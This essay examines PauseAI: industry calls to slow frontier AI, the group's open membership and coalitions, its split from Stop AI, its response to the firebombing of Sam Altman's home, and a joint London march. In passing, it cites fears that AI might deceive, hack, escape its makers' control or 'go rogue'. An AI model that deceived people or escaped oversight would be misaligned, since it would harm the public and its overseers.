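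A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its more than 1,000 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They warned that AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

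The signatories asked for less than some headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the American government to help develop the means of slowing AI down in case this became necessary. A person can support that without wanting AI development to stop.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He said he hadn't signed the open letter of 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking.

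But Amodei distinguished his proposal from PauseAI's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In a passage quoted in AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had previously sought a middle way, because building AI too fast was reckless but not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He had since decided that the risks called for more caution.

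In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's model to estimate that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, but a two-month delay is much shorter than the indefinite halt PauseAI wants.

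PauseAI still demanded a pause. Its campaign *AI not just coming for your job*, under way by June, asked for the most dangerous development to stop until builders could prove to independent evaluators that their systems were safe. Amodei would also give evaluators an important role, but he would let development continue while they worked. The hundreds who marched with PauseAI UK in London in the second half of the year asked for a pause too. PauseAI's theory of change offers an explanation for the companies' more modest plans. It says that people inside AI laboratories tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to focus on making their systems more capable.

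The industry's calls weaken the assumption that only someone who dislikes technology could want frontier AI to slow down, though they don't show that a halt is wise, and they came from people with a commercial interest in continuing. Amodei has spent his career building AI and expects great benefits from it. He rejected a pause, but wrote in the same passage that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe would take many years, and they would pause AI research as soon as possible to begin negotiations with China. Much of their disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety will take and what China will do, and liking technology doesn't determine a person's answer to either question.

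## Who is welcome in PauseAI, and who has joined?

PauseAI welcomes anyone who wants a pause, whatever their reasons. On its values page, it calls this approach "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires". Members can worry about existential risk, cybersecurity or the effect of AI on democracy, and they don't have to like technology or fear extinction.

The second half of the slogan limits the first. An illustrator who wants governments to ban image generators is welcome, but only if she also wants governments to halt frontier AI. PauseAI's three examples of risks are fairly conventional in AI safety. They don't include art, wages or the climate, though the wording doesn't rule these out.

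Another of PauseAI's values is "Anyone can contribute". Many AI safety organisations rely entirely on paid employees, which leaves little for volunteers to do. PauseAI has little choice but to use volunteers on its small budget, and says they let it get things done without much money.

### Joining, protesting and allying

PauseAI's formal requirement for membership is very easy to meet. According to its growth strategy, people become members by filling in a form on its website. PauseAI asks them a couple of questions, such as where they are from and how they can help, and invites them to its Discord server. Volunteers then contact them and try to find them something to do. Members who find a team, offer some of their time and sign an agreement formally become volunteers and can have a PauseAI email address.

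People can sign up and become volunteers at the same time. PauseAI's *Join the Operations Team* tells newcomers to confirm the volunteer agreement on the joining form, which gives them the volunteer role on Discord. Sign-ups are therefore a poor measure of how many people are active. Some of the 681 people who signed up in the week of Coxon's resignation may have gone on to organise protests, while others may have done nothing after sending the form.

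PauseAI comes closest to stating a shared belief on its joining page, where it describes its supporters as people "who believe transformative technologies require public input before they progress beyond human control". An actor worried about copies of her voice and an engineer worried about extinction could both agree with that. Beyond this, the openness is mostly a norm for existing members. PauseAI asks them to make a good first impression on newcomers and to let people join "even if your opinions differ from theirs".

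Ordinary members have little formal power, so PauseAI can admit almost anyone without risking its main demand. Even the invited volunteers on its advisory council must accept a decision once the executives have made it. A thousand new members who cared only about copyright would have no obvious way to replace the demand for a pause. They could still change the movement informally, because they would make up much of the crowd at protests and might run some local groups.

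In America, at least, the standard is higher for the people who run those groups. PauseAI US advertised for volunteers who knew about AI governance to lead local groups for five to ten hours a week.

Protesters agree to a separate code of conduct, which asks them to be nonviolent, welcome people with different perspectives, stand in solidarity with PauseAI's goals, and avoid statements that may undermine its message. The code doesn't mention membership or existential risk, so someone can attend because they are angry about deepfakes. But a protester who came to demand a ban on all AI might break the rule about undermining the message, since PauseAI denies wanting one. PauseAI's general code of conduct, which applies to all its events and online spaces, also concerns how people treat one another, not what they think of AI.

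Organisations can ally with PauseAI without joining it. PauseAI tells its members to look for common interests with other groups and not to push them away over differences. Its allies keep their own aims. For example, PauseAI UK took part in a coalition protest in London in February 2026. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) said that PauseAI UK wanted a global pause on frontier research, Pull the Plug wanted to halt the harms of current AI products, and Assemble promoted citizens' assemblies. People who came with Pull the Plug did not become PauseAI members by taking part in the march.

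### Elmore's case for a broad church

Elmore has made the fullest case for admitting people with different fears, specifically to PauseAI US. She describes the organisation as a coalition of people who want to pause the training of frontier AI, whatever their reasons. In WIRED's May 2024 article on the protests, she called for the movement to be a "broad church".

Elmore argues that nobody fully understands frontier AI and that it could go wrong in many ways, including some that nobody has predicted. Most policies deal with only one danger. A law against deepfakes won't stop a system from escaping its makers' control, and testing a system for knowledge of biological weapons won't help an illustrator find work. She regards a pause as one of the very few measures that reduce all of these dangers, so people can support it whichever outcome they fear most.

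If she is right, AI ethics activists and people who fear extinction have no reason to fight each other. Both groups would benefit if companies stopped building more powerful models before they understood them. Campaigners also wouldn't have to choose between current harms and possible future ones.

Elmore says that many kinds of people have joined PauseAI US on these terms. They include:

- artists who object to the use of their work and fear for their jobs
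- members of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, who want to protect their digital identities
- diplomats concerned about equality between rich and poor countries
- climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes
- people who don't want a technological singularity to leave humans with no meaningful control over their lives.

The leaders' concerns are less varied. Elmore fears extinction most, and she says most leaders across the PauseAI organisations do too. She also worries that AI systems might become sentient, and thinks a pause is the only safe course for their sake. People with other main concerns have therefore joined a movement whose leaders mostly worry more about extinction, though the leaders may sincerely care about those other concerns too.

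Elmore's argument shows that these groups can want the same policy without contradicting themselves, but they might still want other things much more. Suppose a minister offers to pass a strict law on copying actors' voices if campaigners stop asking for a pause. Many actors would be tempted, but someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would consider the offer nearly worthless. The two groups would then have to compete after all, for the minister's attention and for the right to decide what counts as success.

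### Would the coalition drift?

Matrice, the critic who complained about "neo-Luddites", thinks a broad coalition would lead PauseAI to the wrong targets. Matrice wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and also worried about alliances with AI ethicists, environmentalists and lobbyists for copyright owners.

The complaint depends on the fact that governments could restrict image generators, training data, data centres or frontier models, and each choice would help different people. A coalition that doesn't understand these differences may end up campaigning to restrict whatever most of its members dislike. Matrice gives the example of image generators, which anger many people but which almost nobody thinks could cause human extinction.

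Matrice also thinks some popular policies, such as strict copyright rules, could make extinction more likely. Large AI companies can afford deals with large copyright owners, and some owners, such as Disney, are developing AI themselves. Independent researchers often can't pay. EleutherAI, a research group that Matrice considers sympathetic to safety, depends heavily on open datasets. Strict rules could therefore concentrate AI in a few giant companies and weaken some of the people best placed to study its dangers.

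One person who replied had met the leader of the Australian voice actors' association, and they had agreed on many topics, including the need for a government institute to work on AI safety. This counts against the idea that artists care only about copyright, although one friendly meeting doesn't show what the association would campaign for. Matrice was happy to work with anyone who accepted the argument about extinction, and objected mainly to alliances with copyright lobbyists.

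Another defender of PauseAI replied that its focus was on pausing AI, "which will help all anti-AI causes". Matrice disagreed, arguing that a pause on the largest language models would do almost nothing for people with other worries, and that restricting anything smaller would barely reduce the risk of extinction.

Both of them exaggerate. An illustrator who has already lost commissions to an image generator would gain little from a pause, because PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal. A pause could still protect the commissions that only a better generator could take. It would do more for an accountant whose job is safe today because current systems make too many mistakes. Companies can already clone voices, so actors would gain less from a pause and would probably benefit more from a law that required consent. For climate activists, a pause could slow the construction of data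 centres, but companies would still use electricity to run the models they had.

A pause generally does the most to limit harms that grow as AI becomes more capable, and the least to limit harms from wider use of existing systems. PauseAI can therefore honestly tell an accountant that a pause may save her job, but it would have to be more careful about what it promises someone who wants existing products off the market.

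PauseAI's executives control its main demand, which gives the movement some protection against drift. But its proposed ban on copyrighted training data is close to what Matrice feared, although PauseAI wants it partly to slow AI down. If the largest companies could buy licences easily and cheaply, the ban would do little to slow them and would mainly hurt their smaller competitors, as Matrice predicted.

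### What happened with genetically modified crops

A coalition might be worth some drift if it made a pause much more likely. In 2023, a researcher looked for evidence in the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians, but spent only another ten hours on how social movements work and was less confident about the lessons for AI. The researcher also disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

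The history of Europe's campaign against genetic modification is encouraging for protesters. In the mid-1980s, most Europeans had never heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to it rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Major supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and from 1999 the Union stopped approving new ones for about three years. The protests were often small, but the campaign included environmental organisations, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers, and the researcher thought this variety had helped.

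The researcher therefore advised AI protest groups to seek artists as allies. The advice draws on an old idea that laws often pass when moralists and people with a financial interest both want them. During American Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it immoral, and bootleggers profited from the ban because it shut down their legal competitors. In this comparison, people who fear extinction are the Baptists and artists are the bootleggers.

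Artists also looked like promising allies at the time. American screenwriters and actors had recently gone on strike, partly over AI, and European artists had formed a group to lobby for regulation. Artists had filed six copyright lawsuits in the United States. If they won, companies might have to remove artists' work from training data, which would make frontier models harder to build. The researcher suggested that AI protest groups could help with publicity and fundraising.

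The researcher expected alliances with AI ethics groups to be harder, partly because many of them campaign against narrow AI, such as autonomous weapons and police facial recognition, which a halt to frontier training wouldn't stop. Groups that fight algorithmic discrimination have more in common with PauseAI, since both blame a small number of companies, but the ones the researcher looked at weren't asking for a pause. One of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, had dismissed fears of extinction as junk science paid for by corporations. The researcher thought a broad coalition wouldn't help if its members kept quarrelling.

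The history supports the general advice about variety better than the particular advice about artists. The researcher found that the European campaign was not an alliance between environmentalists and businesses that wanted protection from competition. Companies with money at stake mostly opposed it, and lost. Farmers joined the protesters, but they had important motives besides money. The case for recruiting artists as bootleggers therefore rests on other examples, such as laws on recycling and car emissions, which the researcher mentioned only briefly.

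The campaign against modified crops is also only one case, and it had an easier task. European countries could ban the crops on their own, whereas PauseAI wants a treaty that includes the United States and China. The researcher asked whether protests could produce a temporary American pause, which is much less than PauseAI wants.

A reader of the study objected that nearly everyone with technical knowledge of plant biology thinks Europe regulated these crops too strictly. The researcher accepted that scientists generally consider the crops safe, and replied that fears about AI seem better founded, which may well be true. But if the reader was right, the campaign is an awkward model for people who call themselves techno-optimists, because its broad coalition stopped a useful technology that wasn't especially dangerous.

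### Have artists and trade unions joined?

Elmore's list of members is first-hand, but she has a good reason to emphasise variety and gives no numbers. Her general picture is more believable because the founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of new members care much more about something other than extinction. There is much less independent evidence about artists and trade unionists.

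PauseAI used to have an Artist Team. PauseAI said on an earlier version of its website that the team worked on mostly visual projects, "Of course without using AI art". PauseAI Global now lists only three volunteer teams, for operations, onboarding and communications. The Artist Team shows that some members made art for the movement, but they may not have been professional artists or have joined because AI threatened their income.

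Journalists found artists at the February march in London. Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician named Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would let people use AI only for legitimate purposes, which would restrict existing AI much more than PauseAI proposes to. These artists may have come because of Pull the Plug, which a former film story editor helped to found. Their presence shows that artists will march beside PauseAI, but it is weaker evidence that they join it.

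At PauseAI UK's own march later in the year, Yeni Şafak quoted three protesters, who all talked about human extinction or losing control of AI. One, a 33-year-old called Chris, said cybersecurity was also important but was a separate problem. None of the three sounded like the artists at the earlier march, though three people can't represent a crowd, and the reporter may have looked for the most dramatic fears.

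Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles a volunteer who closely fits PauseAI's description of its members. Laiba Rehman, whom Huck calls "no technophobe", was studying astrophysics at the University of Leicester and had begun to learn biology because she hoped to extend human life. She put her degree on hold to campaign after becoming convinced that AI could wipe out humanity before she grew old.

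Several union organizations signed the same statement of principles as PauseAI, but this doesn't make them its members or partners. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Elmore said that individual members of SAG-AFTRA belonged to her community, but she didn't claim that the union had joined.

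Unions also run their own protests against AI, separate from PauseAI's. In June 2025, ABRACA, the Belgian union for animation workers, led a protest against generative AI at the Annecy animation festival in France. More than 20 other European unions for media and entertainment workers supported it. PauseAI's protest that summer was outside Google DeepMind, where about 60 people accused the company of breaking its promises about assessing the risks of a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

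Voice actors in Mexico City protested that summer too, after the national electoral agency copied a dead colleague's voice without permission. They wanted a law requiring consent, credit and royalties for the use of people's voices. Governments could pass such a law without slowing frontier AI, or sign PauseAI's treaty without giving the actors what they wanted. Artists who already have a union fighting for such laws may see little reason to join another organisation, and at least one appeal on PauseAI's behalf to an artists' Facebook group failed.

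## Whom does PauseAI keep out?

PauseAI asks newcomers very little about their beliefs but has many rules for their behavior. Its most serious conflicts have been with people who agreed with it about the danger of AI. It refused to let two activists break the law outside OpenAI, and in 2026 it withdrew its endorsement from the leaders of PauseAI US over the way Elmore writes about people in the AI industry.

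### What protesters agree to

Anyone who joins a protest accepts the eight rules in PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*. The rule on nonviolence also forbids verbal aggression and provoking others. The reason PauseAI gives is that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". Protesters also promise to treat police officers and bystanders with respect, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police.

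A separate rule requires protesters to obey the law. It excludes more people than the rule on nonviolence, because someone who sits quietly across an office doorway isn't violent but may well be breaking the law. Protesters must also follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. The rule about obeying the law applies only during the protest, so read literally, it would admit someone whom police had arrested at another group's sit-in a week earlier.

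PauseAI also limits what protesters say. They agree to avoid statements that may damage the movement and to concentrate on solutions, a rule called "Action over doom". A protester can privately think that humanity is doomed, but PauseAI doesn't want that to be the protest's message.

PauseAI US described its own, stricter rules in November 2025, after a threat to OpenAI's staff (reported in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*). Its volunteers must sign an agreement to be nonviolent and follow the law. Organisers inspect signs and reject any that might seem to hint at violence, such as one with a picture of blood. They also forbid exaggerated or figurative language that might sound like a threat, and assign one volunteer to keep the protest from blocking the pavement.

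Away from protests, PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids harassment, threats, sharing people's private information, and jokes or remarks that demean people for their race, sex, religion or disability. PauseAI can respond to a breach with an informal conversation, a formal warning, a suspension or a permanent ban, and it can refer serious cases to the authorities. A designated safeguarding contact receives reports and can suspend someone while assessing the report. Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, Discord moderators watch the channels day to day and must pass safeguarding concerns to that contact.

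The system looks unfinished, since neither document provides for an appeal and PauseAI still lists the outside contact for complaints about its senior leaders as "to be confirmed".

### No partisan politics

PauseAI's closest principle to a restriction on belief is "No partisan politics", in its *Values*. PauseAI reasons that people are tribal and tend to bundle their opinions into left and right, so if AI safety joined one bundle, the other side might reject it without considering the arguments. PauseAI thinks AI safety is "not that partisan (yet)" and wants to keep it that way, so it asks members not to let their other political views distract them from the pause.

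This makes strategic sense. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and one party almost never holds that many seats. A pause might also have to survive several changes of government. In 2025, PauseAI's American volunteers were among the people who asked their senators to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many other people opposed the moratorium, so the vote is little evidence of PauseAI's influence, but it suggests that AI regulation wasn't yet a partisan issue.

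The principle applies only to what members do together, so they can still hold strong political opinions. A socialist who thinks AI companies exploit workers and a conservative who thinks AI threatens family life can both join. But their reasons for wanting a pause are also political. If the socialist gives a speech about capitalism at a PauseAI protest, the organisers have to decide whether she is explaining her fear of AI or campaigning for something else.

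### Should protesters block the doors?

In 2024, some people on PauseAI's Discord wanted to go beyond marches and leaflets and take disruptive action by holding sit-ins at AI companies. Meindertsma and Elmore decided against it.

The decision fits PauseAI's strategy of winning over politicians and the public, and its fear of looking crazy. PauseAI US has also said its mission is "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". The distinction between a message and a threat matters most when protesters want to block an exit. Employees behind a chained door can't easily leave and don't know what the protesters will do next, even if the protesters may think of the door as a symbol.

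Two activists who disagreed with this decision, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI later that year. PauseAI US says they did so because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told the journalist Sharon Goldman more bluntly, "I kicked them out" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Fortune).

An undated early version of PauseAI's *Teams* lists Reichstadter as the leader of its Mass Mobilization Team, which helped people start local groups. Kirchner's role is less clear. Goldman writes that both men had been involved in PauseAI. PauseAI US says that Kirchner ran his own accounts and protests under the name "No AGI" and that it worked with him on one protest, in February 2024. Both descriptions could be true, since PauseAI's membership is loose.

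### What Stop AI wants

Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. It asks governments to permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI, which it also calls artificial general intelligence. Its reasons for the ban include mass job loss as well as extinction. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its methods to those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British groups that disrupted traffic and public events to demand action on climate change.

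On 21 October 2024, Stop AI planned to block the entrance gate of OpenAI's office with a sit-in. Its press release claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In the forum post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one of its organisers was more cautious. He or she thought that a small group could cause OpenAI persistent trouble and attract public attention, but that many other communities would have to act together to stop AI development.

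The organiser's version is much more believable. A company can train a model in a data centre hundreds of miles from its headquarters, and its programmers can work from home if protesters block the door. A sit-in might still help by making the news. In February 2025, police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of OpenAI's office in Mission Bay, San Francisco, and journalists have covered such arrests far more than an ordinary small protest would deserve.

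Some defenders of confrontation cite the radical flank effect, the idea that an extreme group can make a moderate one seem more reasonable. If the effect applies here, PauseAI might benefit from Stop AI's sit-ins while refusing to take part in them. But the public would have to tell the two groups apart, and their similar names make this hard.

### Did they split over aims or tactics?

The groups differ in both tactics and aims, but PauseAI's own account suggests that tactics caused the break. Their aims overlap a great deal, since PauseAI would also keep superintelligence banned forever if nobody could make it safe. On aims, they disagree mainly about what should happen if somebody could.

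That disagreement is important to some people. In a Stop AI press release, Kirchner said he would find life "not worth living" if AI replaced humans in making scientific discoveries and doing their jobs. Better alignment research wouldn't address this objection, because an AI that did exactly what people wanted might replace them even faster. He also said that the general public finds stopping the technology altogether no more radical than pausing it.

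PauseAI could still have admitted someone who wants a permanent ban, since that person also wants frontier development to halt now. But it would have had to change its rules to allow a plan to chain the doors shut.

PauseAI has treated illegal protest differently from extreme protest. A hunger strike is far more drastic than sitting in a doorway, though it doesn't trap anyone. When activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies in 2025, including Reichstadter at Anthropic's headquarters, PauseAI said that it wasn't behind the strikes but respected the strikers.

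Stop AI, for its part, required nonviolence. In November 2025 it announced that it had expelled Kirchner. It said he had assaulted another member for refusing him access to the group's money and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. According to Stop AI, the victim feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI told the police and warned the companies.

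On 21 November, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Goldman reports that people who called the police that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. No attack took place, and Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. PauseAI US responded by condemning all violence and stressing that it had never worked with Stop AI.

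### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A more direct test came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, of throwing it and then trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) adds that he faced an attempted murder charge. Both reports appeared within days of the attack, before any verdict.

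PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that the suspect had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. It also said that he had no role in PauseAI, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which many peaceful campaigners could have written about a petition.

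Most of these details come from PauseAI, which had an obvious interest in distancing itself from him, though Goldman independently reports the December message. Elmore said he had taken no further steps to join, and that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. If that is right, calling him a PauseAI activist was wrong. Calling him a member is a vaguer claim, because PauseAI asks so little of its members that a few messages on a public server may look like membership to an outsider.

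The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) initially described the suspect as probably a PauseAI follower, then added PauseAI's denial in an update two days after the attack. Goldman's headline called PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI groups", although her article explained their disagreement over breaking the law. The suspect had also visited Stop AI's forum. Stop AI said that he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after a firm yes.

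PauseAI banned him after hearing of the attack, and OPB reports that Discord also banned him. A PauseAI moderator began deleting his messages, which PauseAI says is its normal procedure after a ban, but stopped once the organisation realised that investigators might need them. The deletion could easily have looked like an attempt to hide evidence, but PauseAI disclosed it in its own statement, which makes the innocent explanation more believable.

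PauseAI also argued that movements like it make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them something peaceful to do. But Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, though she accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence.

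A movement might both frighten some people who would never have thought about AI and calm others who were already desperate. If the accusations are true, two years on PauseAI's server and a warning from its moderators didn't restrain this man. But nobody can count the people whom peaceful protest has kept from doing something worse. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such violence on the mere existence of these groups.

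### PauseAI breaks with Elmore

Around the beginning of September 2026, PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Elmore wants a pause, rejects violence and obeys the law. The dispute was about her attacks on people who work for AI companies or cooperate with them. She has written, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them."

PauseAI said it was happy to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Its general code already encouraged members to "Critique ideas, not people". That code covers PauseAI's own events and online spaces, but Elmore had made many of the attacks on her own social media account.

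PauseAI also has a strategic reason to be gentle with the industry. According to PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers worked in the industry for years before leaving. They may reasonably think that others in the industry will leave too if nobody has called them evil.

The announcement started a long argument on LessWrong, under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties with PauseAI US and would probably change the organization's name to do so. Other commenters supported the break but disliked the reason. They thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people have to judge character to decide whom to trust. If the head of a company has broken several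 promises, for example, voters need to know whether he is likely to break the next one.

One commenter suggested that organisations should report what people have done and leave judgements of character to individuals. That would suit PauseAI better than a complete ban. It could still establish that a company broke a promise, but its membership is too varied to assume that everyone thinks the company's chief executive is a bad person.

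Commenters also argued about Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees after a disaster. One critic said the defendants would include safety researchers and considered the proposal an indirect call for state violence. Others replied that societies use fair trials instead of violence, though the comparison with Nuremberg made some readers think of executions under laws that didn't exist when the defendants acted.

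Because PauseAI US is legally separate, PauseAI couldn't dismiss Elmore, and PauseAI US could keep using the name. PauseAI directed its announcement at her organisation's current leaders and said it still looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

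## What happened when PauseAI marched with other groups?

PauseAI can turn away a sign or a speaker at its own protests, but it has much less control over protests it organises with other groups. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK held a joint march in London with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns mainly against AI's present harms.

A protest organised jointly with other groups is riskier for PauseAI's message than an open membership. An illustrator who joins PauseAI at least accepts its demand for a pause, but one who marches beside it with another group hasn't agreed to that demand and may not know about it.

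### Who are Pull the Plug?

Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer. They want the British government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Organisers usually pick ordinary people by lottery, so that the members resemble the population, and have experts brief them before they agree on proposals. Most assemblies only give advice. Pull the Plug said on its website that it would set up its own assembly if ministers preferred to listen to lobbyists.

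This demand is about who should decide, whereas PauseAI wants a particular decision, a pause. An assembly might hear the evidence and vote for a pause, but it might also vote for faster development and better pay for artists. Even a vote for a pause would bind only the British government, and most of the leading companies are American.

When Miller announced the march online, one reader thought binding assemblies would probably be a disaster, because so much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that assemblies pay their members to learn about the subject, so the members end up much better informed than the public. That is a good answer as long as the organisers choose the experts fairly, which would be difficult because experts disagree so widely about extinction.

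Despite its name, Pull the Plug wrote, "We're not pulling the plug on AI." It said its target was a handful of billionaires who make decisions for everyone else. It thought AI was helpful for checking spelling and for tips on home repairs. It complained about lost jobs, copied art, teenagers who confide in chatbots, and discrimination against women and minorities. It also mentioned experts' fears that AI could "go rogue" once it became part of essential infrastructure, so its concerns overlapped with PauseAI's. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that campaigners didn't have to choose between them.

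Both main organisers denied being against AI in general, but they differed over which part of it worried them most and what the government should do.

### Two sign-up pages and two demands

Miller found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and was excited about the march, but he wanted people to be able to tell the two groups apart. So he gave PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and demand, to keep its message focused on the risks of future AI.

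On its sign-up page, PauseAI UK asked the chief executives of all AI companies to say publicly that they supported "a pause in principle", meaning a pause if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. PauseAI regarded such statements as the first step towards a treaty. It said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already told a reporter he would support a pause on these terms, and concluded, "So one down, two to go!" One marcher remembered Hassabis's answer as "I think so", and would have liked something firmer.

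Pull the Plug addressed the government instead. On the sign-up form for its *March Against The Machines* (2026), Pull the Plug asked for citizens' assemblies and offered free food, but didn't mention PauseAI or a pause. People who signed up there could have arrived without knowing they would be marching with a group that wanted to halt frontier AI.

PauseAI UK also seems to have changed its mind about the title. When 24 people had signed up, it was using the same name as its partner, "March Against the Machines". By the time 92 had signed up, it was calling the event an "AI Safety March", though the old name was still at the top of the description. The new title suits a group that says it isn't against technology, since the old one could suggest that it was.

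Miller's review *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) explains this strategy more fully. PauseAI UK concentrates on human-level and superhuman AI because it thinks the worst dangers lie there and expects to grow automatically as AI improves and more people become alarmed. Many of its members have never campaigned before, so it uses a more measured tone than most protest groups. It still talks about job losses and autonomous weapons, which it treats as the nearer end of a range of risks that ends in extinction. Miller also thinks the name helps, because a group called PauseAI can't easily abandon the demand for a pause for a more popular one.

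Separate sign-up pages also let each group write to its own supporters afterwards. But they can't keep the groups' messages apart on the day, because a passer-by at King's Cross who sees 300 people marching can't tell which group each of them signed up with.

According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition's official statement jointly asked for AI to be safe and under the public's democratic control, then listed the citizens' assemblies and the global pause as separate demands. The joint request is close to PauseAI's own description of its aims, so PauseAI had to compromise very little to sign the statement.

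### From OpenAI's office to a church hall

The marchers met at noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. They walked past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, all near King's Cross station, and finished at a church in Bloomsbury. A woman called Lydia warmed up the crowd at each stop and introduced the speakers.

PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk. Fournes told the crowd outside DeepMind that they had different concerns, including labour, art and human dignity, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Tavera warned about autonomous weapons and compared AI with the first nuclear weapons, arguing that countries could choose to cooperate.

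Some guests talked about other subjects. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London, had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple for 36 million customers over its App Store prices. Real Media, a news site sympathetic to the march, reports that she wanted regulators to audit the algorithms of digital platforms and punish companies for the harm they cause. Transformer reports that she hardly mentioned AI.

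Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said that developers of about 140 new British data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts of power, more than the 45 gigawatts the whole country had used at its peak on the coldest day that February. Developers often request more than they end up using, so the requests don't mean that British demand is about to double, but they do explain why climate campaigners came. Marchers often mentioned data centres and water to Transformer, and the environmental group Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the event.

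Outside Google, another speaker praised Merlin, an app that uses AI to identify birds from their songs. This praise closely fits PauseAI's claim to accept narrow AI, but it deeply offended one PauseAI supporter in the crowd, a birdwatcher who thought people should learn birdsong from old cassettes and from old men in bird hides.

Other organisations brought their own demands. Mad Youth Organise wanted a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health services, and Black Sox campaigned for fairer treatment of Africa and the Global South. Governments could meet either group's demands without slowing frontier AI.

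At the church, Assemble, the group that promotes citizens' assemblies, ran a small imitation of one. People sat at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. Each group chose someone to summarise its discussion for the room, and then one person summed up what all the groups had said.

One marcher described how this worked at a table of six, where three people were worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. The table's summary and the final summary of the whole room both mentioned extinction first, then a long list of other concerns. The marcher thought a fair summary of the table would have given extinction as much space as everything else combined, but would have felt rude insisting on it. Another table reported that its members could all agree on one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

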